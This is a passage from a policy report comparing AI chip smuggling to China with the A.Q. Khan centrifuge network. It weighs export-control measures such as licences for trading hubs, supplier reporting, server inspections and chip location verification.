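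The Shenzhen project has also needed more time than Pakistan's. Pakistan first enriched uranium 28 months after Khan left Amsterdam, while the Shenzhen machine produced light about six years after the recruiting drive began. If the first chips come in 2030, they will have taken 11 years. Pakistan took roughly ten years to accumulate enough uranium for a bomb, which was its goal. A chipmaker that has just made its first chips would only be starting to improve its yield.

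Pakistan could also make up for poor centrifuges by building more of them. China could likewise make up for a weak EUV light source by building more machines, if it accepted the cost. But more machines wouldn't make up for bad mirrors, which blur the pattern on every wafer. Khan could usually find another supplier, whereas only Zeiss makes EUV mirrors of the quality ASML uses, and it sells them only to ASML.

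## What the centrifuge and chip cases share, and where they differ

Few of the chip cases closely resemble Khan's theft at Almelo. Most involve ordinary traders and finished goods, and a comparison that suits the Shenzhen lithography project may not suit a warehouse of servers in Malaysia. Writers on AI policy have compared chips with nuclear technology for several years, but they have not all compared the same things.

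### Earlier comparisons

In CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), Fist and Grunewald make the comparison in one sentence, calling Iran and North Korea's use of smuggled dual-use goods to build their nuclear programmes a "direct analogy". They used it to support a forecast that chip smuggling, then mostly the work of independent traders, would grow and become more organised as AI mattered more to the Chinese state. They guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or possibly a few thousand, would reach China in 2023. Their later median estimate for 2024 was 140,000, so they were right about the growth. They may have been wrong about the organisation, since no court has found that the Chinese state directs the server trade.

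*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) compares a chip processing data to a centrifuge enriching uranium, and a data centre to an enrichment plant. Governments watch a country's enrichment capacity because it determines the "breakout time", the shortest time in which the country could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Computing capacity similarly limits how soon a developer can train a large model.

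In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a treaty called the "Secure Chips Agreement", whose members would export large numbers of advanced chips only to countries that accept inspection of their AI industries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty ties nuclear exports to IAEA safeguards in the same way. Belfield thinks chips might be easier to control, because each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making an AI chip depend on one to three companies. That is a good argument about lithography machines and foundries, but it hardly applies to servers, which almost any trader can buy and resell.

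*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that governments treat AI chips like enriched uranium, the material centrifuges produce. It argues that more computing makes AI more capable, much as more fissile material gives a bomb a larger yield. The parallel is loose, because a state with half a bomb's worth of uranium has no bomb, whereas a company with half the chips it wants can train a smaller model or take twice as long. Stopping part of the supply can therefore keep a country from having any nuclear weapon, but it will only make AI development slower or more expensive.

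*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) uses a different precedent, CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. Its list of controlled goods kept growing, which made the controls harder to enforce and encouraged supplier countries to defect. The Soviet Union got around them through smuggling, espionage and transshipment, and it fell behind for reasons other than a failure to obtain key technologies. CoCom is probably the better guide to the politics of chip controls, because its target was also a large industrial rival that wanted a wide range of commercial goods. The Khan cases show in much more detail how individual orders got through.

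No published work seems to compare chip smuggling with Khan's network at any length, so the comparison below is based on the facts of the cases. Specialists in either field might weigh those facts differently.

### Seven features of Khan's trade

| Feature | Centrifuge cases | Chip cases | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders at the supplier | Khan at FDO, Urs Tinner at SCOPE | Former TSMC and Samsung engineers; a founder of Super Micro, who denies the charges | Mainly where know-how leaks |
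| Buyers with a plausible business | An "oil and gas" order in Malaysia, a Swiss letterbox company | Sophgo, a Southeast Asian server buyer, a Florida property company | Yes |
| Trading hubs | Dubai | Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand | Yes |
| Suppliers who profit from not asking | FDO, probably SCOPE's managers | Nvidia and TSMC had a similar incentive | The incentive, yes; the conduct is unproven |
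| Checks at first sale only | Hardly any checks after export | A few later inspections, which dummy servers could fool | Partly |
| Governments with other aims | The Afghan war, then al-Qaeda | A trade truce, rare earths, a share of sales revenue | Yes |
| Discovery years late | About 16 years for Iran | One or two years for dies and servers, nine for Samsung's recipe | Mainly where know-how leaks |

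The two cases are most alike in their use of a plausible buyer. SCOPE's machinists had drawings of the parts but did not know what they were for, and TSMC had Sophgo's design file but says it did not know that it was supplying Huawei. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *AI Chip Smuggling*, finds shell companies, Southeast Asian intermediaries and fake compliance audits in two smuggling cases from March 2026. Khan's associates also used shell companies and intermediaries, but they did not need to fake audits because nobody came to inspect the goods.

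Insiders matter less in the server trade than in the other cases. Khan had to be inside Urenco's project to learn which parts to order and from whom. Someone buying Nvidia servers can find the model number on a website, and mainly needs money and a company that looks legitimate. If the charges against Super Micro's co-founder are true, he made a very large fraud easier, but the smaller schemes worked without an insider like him.

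Officials sometimes check chips after the first sale. BIS inspected both Megaspeed and the buyer in the Super Micro case, but it makes few such visits. CNAS reports that the agency carried out about 1,000 end-use checks in 2021, across all controlled products, and had no reliable way of knowing where exported AI chips were supposed to be. Dutch officials in the 1980s had even less information, since most of what Slebos shipped needed no licence and so left no licensing record.

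In both periods governments put other goals ahead of stopping the leakage, but they did so differently. The United States never gave Pakistan permission to buy centrifuge parts. It objected, and then exempted Pakistan from the sanctions. With chips, Washington changed the export rules. It licensed sales of the H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue, and it suspended the affiliates rule as part of a truce over rare earths. This is more open than the approach of the 1980s, and Congress can at least argue about it. But chip companies can now hope to lobby for permission to make the kind of sales that centrifuge suppliers could make only by smuggling.

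Investigators have found chip hardware much faster than they found Khan's centrifuges, but they also have less time to act. Iran had its drawings for about 12 years before it put uranium gas into a machine, so even a late discovery left governments a chance to interfere. A server works as soon as someone switches it on. CNAS estimated that the performance per dollar of high-end AI chips doubles roughly every two years. If a chip's value falls at that rate, it delivers half of its lifetime value in its first two years. By that measure, the year or two that investigators needed in the Sophgo and Super Micro cases was rather long.

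### What a single leak is worth

A centrifuge design lets the buyer make more centrifuges. Iran turned drawings and worn-out samples into a plant with thousands of machines, and no government could have undone the sale. A smuggled chip, by contrast, provides only its own computing power. The harm from a shipment of servers is therefore limited, and a government that misses one shipment can still usefully stop the next.

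The number of smuggled chips a government can tolerate depends on how many a developer needs. In 2023 CNAS estimated that a leading model would need thousands or tens of thousands, and hoped enforcement could limit smuggling to tens or hundreds of chips a year. Smuggling seems to have been far above that target by every published estimate.

The limit does not apply to production equipment and know-how. A lithography scanner can print more than a million dies a year, and an engineer who knows how to raise yields can teach others. These leaks resemble Khan's sales much more than the server trade does, but no single dealer has offered them all. According to FAS's *A Study of the AQ Khan Network*, Christopher Clary's thesis on Khan argued that the supplier networks, the material, the enrichment technology and the warhead designs were all outside state control for the first time. The chip industry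 has no dealer who could sell a complete fab with the recipes and the staff. China has had to assemble these things from many separate sources, and its government has the money and patience to do so.

The cases also differ in what the machines produce. A kilogram of enriched uranium can go into only one bomb, while a trained AI model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. Sastry and colleagues consider this a significant limit of the nuclear analogy, because nothing in nuclear proliferation corresponds to a developer publishing its model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A company that cannot buy enough chips to train a leading model may be able to download one and run it on far fewer. Chip controls don't prevent this, but they still limit how many people the company can serve.

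### One bomb programme, many generations of chips

A weapons programme can stop buying centrifuges once it has enough. Libya wanted 10,000, which would have produced enough uranium for eight to ten bombs a year for as long as they ran. The uranium would also have remained usable, so each year's output would have added to the stockpile.

Belfield thinks AI chips are hard to stockpile because they go out of date. Suppose smugglers bring in the same number of up-to-date chips, N, every year, and a chip loses half its value every two years. Last year's chips then count for 71 percent of a new one, and those from the year before for 50 percent. The total is N × (1 + 0.71 + 0.50 + 0.35 + …), which never exceeds about 3.4N however long the smuggling lasts. If N is 140,000, the smuggled stock would level off at the equivalent of about 480,000 new chips. In practice chips don't lose value so smoothly,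 and a fast-growing trade would build up a larger stock. But smugglers would still have to keep ordering new chips, and each order gives investigators another chance to catch them.

A government gains less from catching a shipment of chips than from catching a shipment of centrifuge parts. Delaying Libya's plant for three years would have meant three years without a Libyan bomb. Keeping a batch of chips out of China slows a Chinese company only temporarily unless the government also stops later batches. Chip controls therefore need steady enforcement for as long as the competition lasts, but the agency that enforces them has changed its rules several times since 2022.

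### A buyer with its own industry

Most of Khan's customers were short of engineers, machine shops or both. China has the world's third- or fourth-largest companies in several parts of the chip business, hundreds of thousands of engineers and a domestic market large enough to support a second-best product. Denying Libya technology could leave it with crates of equipment it did not know how to use, whereas denying China technology leaves a gap in the market that Huawei, SMIC and CXMT are eager to fill, and each sale they make pays for further improvement.

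A capable buyer can also make more of what leaks. Libya got 20 working centrifuges but never enriched any uranium, while Huawei turned dies from TSMC into hundreds of thousands of processors. The Libyan case is therefore a poor reason to be confident that chip controls will hold. It shows how much local skill matters, which suggests that a leak to China will do more harm than the same leak would have done in Libya.

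### A treaty most states accept, and a rule many dispute

Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, thinks the Non-Proliferation Treaty has worked much better than people expected. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, he counted only five states then outside the treaty, and nine known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work after joining. He says all but Iraq and Syria gave up that work voluntarily or under persuasion, well short of a weapon. He must be leaving out North Korea, which joined, bought from Khan and then withdrew. Even so, almost every government has promised either not to build nuclear weapons or not to help others do so, so Germany and Italy could stop the *BBC China* without having to explain why Libya should not have centrifuges.

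The chip controls have no such agreement behind them. Singapore does not enforce American export law as such, and the US decision to allow H200 sales complicated a smuggling prosecution in Houston. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that allies such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan find it hard to plan around the reversals in Washington, where the president is relaxing controls while Congress tries to tighten them. A Malaysian official asked to stop a shipment may reasonably wonder whether such shipments will become legal within months.

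Belfield admits that a chip treaty would face the same complaint of unfairness as the nuclear one. The nuclear treaty gave states without the bomb something in return, and his proposal would too, by offering chips to countries that accept inspection. The present controls offer China no such benefit, so China has no reason to help enforce them.

### Could states have built centrifuges without Khan?

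Export controls rest on the assumption that a country will have trouble making what it cannot buy. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that this is no longer true of basic centrifuges, which engineers developed in the 1960s. He finds that nearly all states could build them without foreign help or materials that governments could control. His evidence includes formerly secret American and British studies and the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says he also interviewed the technical directors of programmes in nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran.

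Summaries of Kemp's count differ a little. Jenkins says that 13 of the 20 states with enrichment facilities built them without outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports 21 programmes, and 14 countries that succeeded with "only a minimum of technical and human resources". Both come to about two-thirds. The blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes Kemp's estimate that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that makes fuel for one bomb a year. It would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

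Kemp concludes that governments should worry less about technology and more about why states want the bomb. Most countries that could build one have chosen not to, and he thinks security guarantees, trade and the stigma of nuclear weapons explain this better than export controls do.

Kemp's evidence that many states developed centrifuges alone is strong, but it gives weaker support to the claim that nearly all states could, because the countries that tried were not a random sample. Italy and Sweden, two of his examples, had advanced engineering industries. Kemp names Libya and possibly Iraq as states whose own institutions held them back, and he accepts that controls can make such weaknesses worse. He also thinks controls help keep better centrifuges from spreading. Jenkins reads him as saying that controls force a state to develop the technology at home and spend time on problems a supplier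 could have solved. That is a real burden, as Iran found when it could not buy magnets in bulk.

Montgomery argues in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that Khan's help slowed his customers down. The plans Khan took were incomplete and inaccurate, they were for a machine Urenco had already abandoned, and nobody had explained the designers' choices to him. Pakistan had been considering a simpler machine with a single short tube, which needs no bellows and avoids vibrations during start-up. It dropped that machine for Khan's more difficult design, which Iran and Libya then inherited. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that the Pakistani design took six years to complete, compared with an average of two years for countries that developed the simple kind themselves.

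Montgomery adds that the network made its customers easier to catch. They all needed the same parts, so intelligence agencies learned what to look for, and exposing the network also exposed its customers. Knowledge of the machines also helped saboteurs attack Iran's plant, including with the Stuxnet computer virus. He therefore considers the spread of Khan's centrifuges, on balance, a success for non-proliferation.

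Montgomery is persuasive about Iran, which might well have done better with a modest design of its own. But a state with a finished design still has to build the machines, and simple ones enrich so little that it needs more of them. The Dutch investigators also thought the theft had saved Pakistan considerable time. North Korea chose the better P-2 centrifuge and made it work. Montgomery grants that this probably enlarged North Korea's stockpile, though its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium. The benefits of exposure depended on the CIA and MI6 infiltrating the network, which nobody could have counted on in 1987.

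Kemp's argument does not transfer easily to chips. It depends on the required technology staying the same, since a centrifuge from the 1960s still makes bomb fuel while the world's workshops have kept improving. In AI the requirements keep rising. A processor that matched Nvidia's best in 2022 is now far behind, so China can improve every year and still not catch up. His argument applies better where an old chip is good enough, as it is for many military uses, because export controls are unlikely to keep old chips out of China's reach for long.

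Montgomery asks whether exports can give the seller leverage by making buyers dependent and discouraging them from developing their own technology. Supporters of legal H200 sales to China make much the same argument. Khan's customers do seem to have been slow to make their own centrifuges while they could still hope to buy them. But letting Iran struggle with bad centrifuges did little harm, whereas an H200 can train models as soon as it is installed. The seller would be giving China computing power now in the hope of weakening Huawei later.

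### Whether denial has slowed China

The most concrete evidence about China's computing power comes from satellite photographs of Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, where Huawei has one of the country's largest AI data centres. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the cooling units on the roofs to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's sales figures to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimated that the site has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. The largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much.

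The exact figure is uncertain because nobody outside has seen the chips, but even the top of the range is far below Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. The method would not work on a secret centrifuge plant. Horinger's four AI buildings can supply up to 286 megawatts to their computers and must remove the heat, while Kemp's plant would need one generator.

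Huawei's production is even further behind. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million processors with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million with the power of 23 million H100s. Huawei's total is a little under 4 percent of Nvidia's, or about 25 times less, the figure given in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). In testimony to Congress, Feith, who supports the controls, cited a lower estimate of 1 to 2 percent of American output from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. These estimates use different methods and come partly from people who favour controls, but all show a very large gap.

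Much of what Huawei makes depends on earlier leaks. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 910C processors and 600,000 older 910B processors by the end of March 2026. Those processors contain about 2.4 million dies, so the Sophgo order alone could have supplied all of them, although SMIC certainly made some. Epoch AI also expects about a third of the 2026 processors to use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output might stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times China's whole usable supply that year, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

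The controls probably account for much of this. They keep SMIC from buying EUV machines, and its best process packs transistors only half as densely as the TSMC process that Nvidia is moving to. Huawei has also shrunk the dies in its newest processor, the Ascend 950, probably because too many of the large dies SMIC makes are unusable. Huawei put off selling its AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

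Legal sales could do more to close the gap than smuggling has. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved 879,000 chips for China. If most were H200s, they would provide about as much raw computing power as everything Huawei makes this year. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028, and companies had asked to ship over 3.4 million chips.

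China is not as far behind the United States in total computing stock as Huawei's output alone suggests, presumably because it also has chips that it imported, legally or not, and chips from other Chinese designers. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage in total stock at about nine to one.

Chinese AI models are behind by much less than these ratios might suggest. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a lag of up to nine months, and blames both the controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the answers of a better one). Chatham House concludes from such results that chips are no longer the chokepoint, because developers can get more out of the same hardware with better algorithms. Its main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a very good model at a low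 price. The example is weaker than it looks, because DeepSeek trained that model on Nvidia's H800, a cut-down but still good chip.

A lag of months also understates how much the controls hold China back. A company can train one impressive model with a modest number of chips, but it needs many more to run experiments and serve hundreds of millions of users. Chinese labs also have less money than their American competitors, and may not all have the same goals. Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. So some of the lag would probably exist without any controls, and nobody has a good way to separate the causes.

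Critics also say the controls speed up China's efforts to do without American technology. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips have begun to run popular models and are starting to train them. Huawei does gain customers from the controls who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, and those customers help improve its software. But China wanted its own chip industry well before October 2022. CXMT, Fujian Jinhua and the recruiting drive for the Shenzhen project all came earlier. The controls seem to have made a long-standing policy more urgent while making the equipment for it harder to get. At least through 2026, the lack of equipment and memory has held Huawei back more than the extra customers have helped it.

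The effect on Beijing may last longer. The Chinese government has itself limited H200 imports, so American officials could not end China's shortage just by issuing more licences.

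## Which controls the centrifuge history supports for chips

Most proposals for tightening chip controls address a failure that also helped Khan. Some would probably have stopped a known shipment, while others would only have left better records of it.

### Licences for trading hubs

Dubai was useful to Khan because goods could arrive there without anyone asking where they would go next. Malaysia and Singapore were similarly convenient for the server trade until 19 November 2026, when the rule BIS had released three days earlier took effect.

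An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, countries that BIS considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add other countries. Buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Johor without a licence, but sales to a Malaysian competitor there require one.

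The rule also covers rented computing, in every country. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS decides these applications case by case. It sets the threshold for "significant" at a total processing performance of 12 million, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on, summed over all the chips. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. The Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with hard drives in 2025 had about 300 servers there. If each held eight H100s, their employer was renting about three times the threshold.

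According to Morrison Foerster, BIS adds together data centres that are networked to work as one. The licence requirement continues after the sale, so an owner who takes on a big Chinese customer years later needs a licence then. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". Smaller rentals and commercial recommender systems, which choose videos or products for users, still need no licence, although the chips that run recommender systems could also train a language model.

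The licence requirement would probably have made the Super Micro scheme harder. A little-known company would have had to tell BIS why it wanted $2.5 billion of servers, and BIS could have asked questions before the first delivery. But officials can only judge the customer an applicant describes, as the licences for Sihai Cheng's pressure sensors showed. The exemption for American buyers has a similar weakness, since the front companies in the Houston and Tampa cases were American.

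Smugglers can also move to countries not on the list. Tahir planned to make his aluminium parts in Turkey before he chose Malaysia, and a server broker can move more easily because he has no factory to relocate. BIS can add a sixth country, but only after it notices the new route. By restricting rentals, the rule also removes a lawful alternative to smuggling that was easier to monitor.

It is uncertain how strictly BIS will apply the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the May guidance on Chinese companies' foreign affiliates, restated a requirement from November 2023. A reminder two and a half years later suggests that many sellers had overlooked the requirement or saw little risk in ignoring it. The agency also did not write the November remote-access rule on its own initiative. The Bureau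 of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a Commerce Department "scrambling" to look tough after reports that it had overlooked smuggling.

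### How the hub countries reacted

Singapore expects to cope with US chip controls. Nvidia attributed 22 percent of its revenue to Singapore in 2025, but buyers used only 1 percent of the chips there, according to Tham (2026), in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. Most of the rest went to other countries without passing through Singapore. The prime minister was more concerned about local companies that need the chips for their own use, and his government has begun talks with BIS about "trusted access" for those companies.

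Malaysia has much more to lose. It approved data-centre and cloud projects worth 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, more than a third of all approved investment. Even before the rule came out, bankers said about half of the financing deals for new data centres had stalled (Teoh 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*).

A property consultant quoted in Mustaffa's (2026) *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* said investors had become choosier but had not left. An unnamed former project manager in Shanghai thought up to half of the capacity under contract in Southeast Asia might never be built. His guess is plausible if, as he said, operators had set aside half of their future electricity for Chinese clients. Data centres that mainly serve social media and online shops are less exposed.

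The Malaysian government has told data centres to comply. It has also asked them not to serve Megaspeed or the six companies BIS listed with it, and is reviewing chip shipments for illegal re-exports (Alhadjri and Zain (2026), in *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). But on 1 December the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament that he would not accept conditions that kept Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips there for their own markets.

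According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), he was willing to let Washington require American companies to export their Malaysian-made chips only to the United States. The November rule mainly covers chips going into Malaysian data centres, so he may have been describing a separate negotiation. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter licensing, which gives Malaysia a strong reason to cooperate and some reason to resent the rule.

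Brazil is the exception, since none of the known smuggling cases went through it. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) criticizes BIS for never explaining the choice, and suggests that the reason may be a project at the port of Pecém, where TikTok plans a large data centre.

### What suppliers must ask and report

Suppliers gave some of the earliest warnings about Khan. Emerson was suspicious of Butt's telephone call in August 1975, and Slebos's old employer refused to shape the steel tubes and reported him. Pakistan got its parts anyway, because another company usually took the order and no government collected the warnings and acted on them. A duty to refuse bad customers therefore needs to come with a duty to report them, preferably to one office that can see when the same buyer tries another supplier.

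American exporters already have to act on warning signs, and under the regulations officials can infer knowledge from a seller's "willful avoidance of facts". Exporters have no general duty to report an order they turn down. Banks must report suspicious transactions, and the Treasury and BIS have asked them to watch for payments that suggest evasion of export controls. In the El Monte case, the money allegedly came from Hong Kong and mainland China while the goods were addressed to freight companies in Southeast Asia, a mismatch that a bank might have noticed before a customs officer did.

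Customer checks are most useful when they include a visit. Cotton (2025) relayed press reports to the commerce secretary that Megaspeed's offices in Malaysia and Singapore were nearly empty and that the few employees there rarely saw the executives. Yet the company had accounted for nearly 2 percent of its American supplier's worldwide data-centre sales in a year. A cloud company does not need many office staff, but a salesperson who had seen those offices should have asked where the servers were. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

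The November rule requires exporters, foundries and data centres to look into who directly or indirectly owns their customers. The presumption that foundries have faced since January 2025 goes further, and would have forced TSMC to get good evidence before it filled Sophgo's order. The presumption also disrupts makers of ordinary chips.

Fines have to be large to change a supplier's behaviour. Suppose a company keeps 70 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs, roughly as Nvidia does. If the fine is twice the value of the sale, as it was for Applied Materials, the company loses money on average from illegal sales once the chance of being caught exceeds 35 percent. If the fine is 27 percent of the sale, as in Seagate's settlement, the company makes money even if BIS always catches it. This calculation leaves out prison, lost export privileges and bad publicity, which may worry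 executives more.

The Commerce Department says that its penalties are now eighteen times what they were under the Biden administration. A few very large settlements could account for most of that increase, so it does not show that enforcement is eighteen times as strict. The department also says that prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations.

Informants could raise the chance that smugglers get caught. The workers who relabelled boxes and set up dummy servers may have known more than any inspector. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a Senate bill from 2025, would give informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fine. Frits Veerman, by contrast, probably lost his job for reporting Khan. Rewards would also attract false tips, and BIS would need staff to sort through them.

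### Inspecting machines after the sale

An inspector can't learn whether servers work just by counting them, as the dummy servers in the Super Micro case showed.

An inspector can detect fake servers by testing a random sample. If a fraction f of the servers are fake and the inspector switches on n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one fake is 1 − (1 − f)^n. If half are fake, five tests will find one 97 percent of the time. If a tenth are fake, 30 tests will find one 96 percent of the time. A test proves only that the servers were there that day. Servers still in their boxes are harder to interpret. According to Cotton's letter, American officials found controlled chips still in boxes at a Malaysian data centre. The owner could have been waiting for electricity to run them or for a lorry to take them elsewhere.

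BIS is small for this job. It has about a dozen export control officers abroad, and for years a single officer in Singapore covered most of Southeast Asia. Its budget was about $191 million in 2025, less than a tenth of what the buyer in the Super Micro case spent on servers. Congress raised it to about $235 million for 2026, still less than Applied Materials paid in its February 2026 settlement.

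Malaysia alone has 117 approved data-centre projects. Visiting each twice a year would take 234 inspections, almost a quarter of the roughly 1,000 that BIS carried out worldwide in 2021 for all controlled products. Hiring more officers would cost little compared with the value of the trade they watch, but officers also need permission to enter the sites. Singapore gave them permission to enter Megaspeed in June 2025 and has offered to allow further inspections.

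### Chips that report their location

A chip could confirm its location every day, much more often than an inspector visits. The Chip Security Act, which Cotton introduced in the Senate in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have location verification and exporters to tell BIS when they learn that a chip has been diverted.

One method uses the time a signal takes to travel to work out a chip's maximum distance from a computer at a known place, though not its exact location. The computer sends the chip a request, and the chip returns a cryptographic signature that identifies it. Signals cover about 200 kilometres of optical fibre per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres. If the computer is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in mainland China.

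Such checks might have exposed the Super Micro scheme within days, because dummy servers cannot respond. They would not have helped with the dies TSMC made for Sophgo, which were not yet finished processors, or with rented chips, which were where they were supposed to be. A missing response proves little, since data centres switch machines off for many innocent reasons, but an officer can use it to decide which warehouse to visit first.

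The main objections concern trust. Nvidia argues that building remote controls into chips would create weaknesses that hackers could exploit, and China's internet regulator summoned the company in July 2025 over suspected back doors in the H20. A location check does not need the power to disable a chip, but foreign customers may doubt that Washington would stop at checking location. Nvidia has developed optional software that can report location, so the remaining dispute is largely about whether such checks should be compulsory and who sees the results.

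### Help from other governments

Germany and Italy helped stop the *BBC China* because American and British agencies told them what was on board. Singapore and Malaysia say they are not getting enough information of this kind. Wong reports that Singapore's prime minister said his investigators had asked the United States for information about Megaspeed and "not all of it was forthcoming". According to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), Malaysia's trade minister said he had seen no evidence that data-centre tenants had re-exported chips, and wanted names and shipping documents.

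The complaint is credible, because prosecutors of Khan's associates had the same trouble with secret intelligence, though both governments may also find it convenient to wait for American evidence. Washington can hardly expect foreign police to raid a large local investor without showing them the evidence.

Matching laws across countries would help too, since gaps like the one SCOPE used can also let chips through. The permit requirement closed part of Malaysia's gap, and the country is considering a law to monitor how data centres use chips (AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026)). Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own export blacklist in 2025, so a Taiwanese company that supplies them without a permit now breaks Taiwanese law as well. Singapore is working on an arrangement that would let American officials do more of their own enforcement there.

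A chip version of Resolution 1540 is not achievable, because China has a veto in the Security Council. A smaller agreement among the countries that make or host the chips is more realistic. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group tell one another when they refuse an export licence, so that the buyer cannot simply try another country. Chip-exporting countries could do the same without a treaty.

Allies have difficulty matching US controls because Washington keeps changing them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) put off the affiliates rule, which covers companies owned by listed firms, for another two months, until 10 January 2027. An ally that had copied the rule in 2025 would now have stricter controls on those companies than the United States.

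### Protecting know-how

Khan got access to classified drawings despite security checks because FDO and UCN did not enforce the limits on his clearance. Restricting each employee's access and recording it would have addressed this failure better than a more thorough background check. In the 2-nanometre case, TSMC detected irregularities, which led to arrests, but by then the leak had been going on for about two years. Computer logs would not have caught the Samsung researcher who copied a recipe into a notebook by hand.

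Trade-secret law usually takes effect after the technology has leaked, as with the Samsung recipe at CXMT. Heavy sentences may deter other engineers, but the fab in Hefei still has the recipe. Stricter non-compete agreements act earlier, but they seriously harm engineers who have stolen nothing and may have only one other local employer to go to.

Screening by nationality has a worse record. The Justice Department's China Initiative ran from 2018 to 2022, and several of its cases against academics collapsed. The department ended it partly because its name and pattern of cases had made people think it treated Chinese-born scientists as suspects. Suspicion can also drive experts towards the country a government is worried about. In 1955 the United States deported the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen after five years under suspicion, and he went on to lead China's missile programme. The former ASML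 engineers in Shenzhen were mostly Chinese-born and recently retired, so a company might keep more of its knowledge by paying retired specialists well than by distrusting its current employees.

Broad controls would also harm universities. American export rules largely exempt research intended for publication. Removing that exemption would slow work on chips everywhere, including in the countries trying to stay ahead, but would barely affect process recipes, which companies never publish.

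### Working on demand instead

All of these measures restrict supply. Kemp thinks governments should spend more effort addressing why states want the bomb, and Libya's case partly supports this view, since Gaddafi wanted trade and better relations more than centrifuge parts. The equivalent argument about chips is that smuggling would shrink if Chinese companies could buy or rent enough computing power legally.

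The record so far gives little sign that legal access reduces smuggling, which flourished while renting chips abroad was still mostly legal. Licensed H200s are no substitute for the Blackwell chips in recent smuggling cases. They also could not have met all of the demand, because the rule in the Federal Register required exporters to certify that production for China would not take foundry capacity from American customers.

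A political agreement could also reduce demand if both governments accepted limits on the most dangerous uses of AI and could verify each other's compliance. Chinese companies would still want good chips for ordinary business, because no large technology company can do without computing power, whereas a country can give up a bomb at little commercial cost. Demand is therefore the better target in nuclear policy but a less promising one for chips, though legal sales of weaker chips may still reduce the number of buyers willing to deal with smugglers.

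### Ranking the measures

The order below reflects how well the centrifuge and chip cases support each measure, not how much each would achieve if it worked perfectly.

| Rank | Measure | Best support | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supplier checks with reports to one office | Emerson's suspicions in 1975; the Sophgo order | Too many reports for BIS to read |
| 2 | Shared intelligence and matching laws | The *BBC China*; the gap in Malaysian law that SCOPE used | American policy keeps changing |
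| 3 | Inspections that test the machines | The dummy servers; the missing customer in the El Monte case | Few officers, and they need permission |
| 4 | Licences for hub countries | Dubai; the Super Micro orders | False customers can get real licences |
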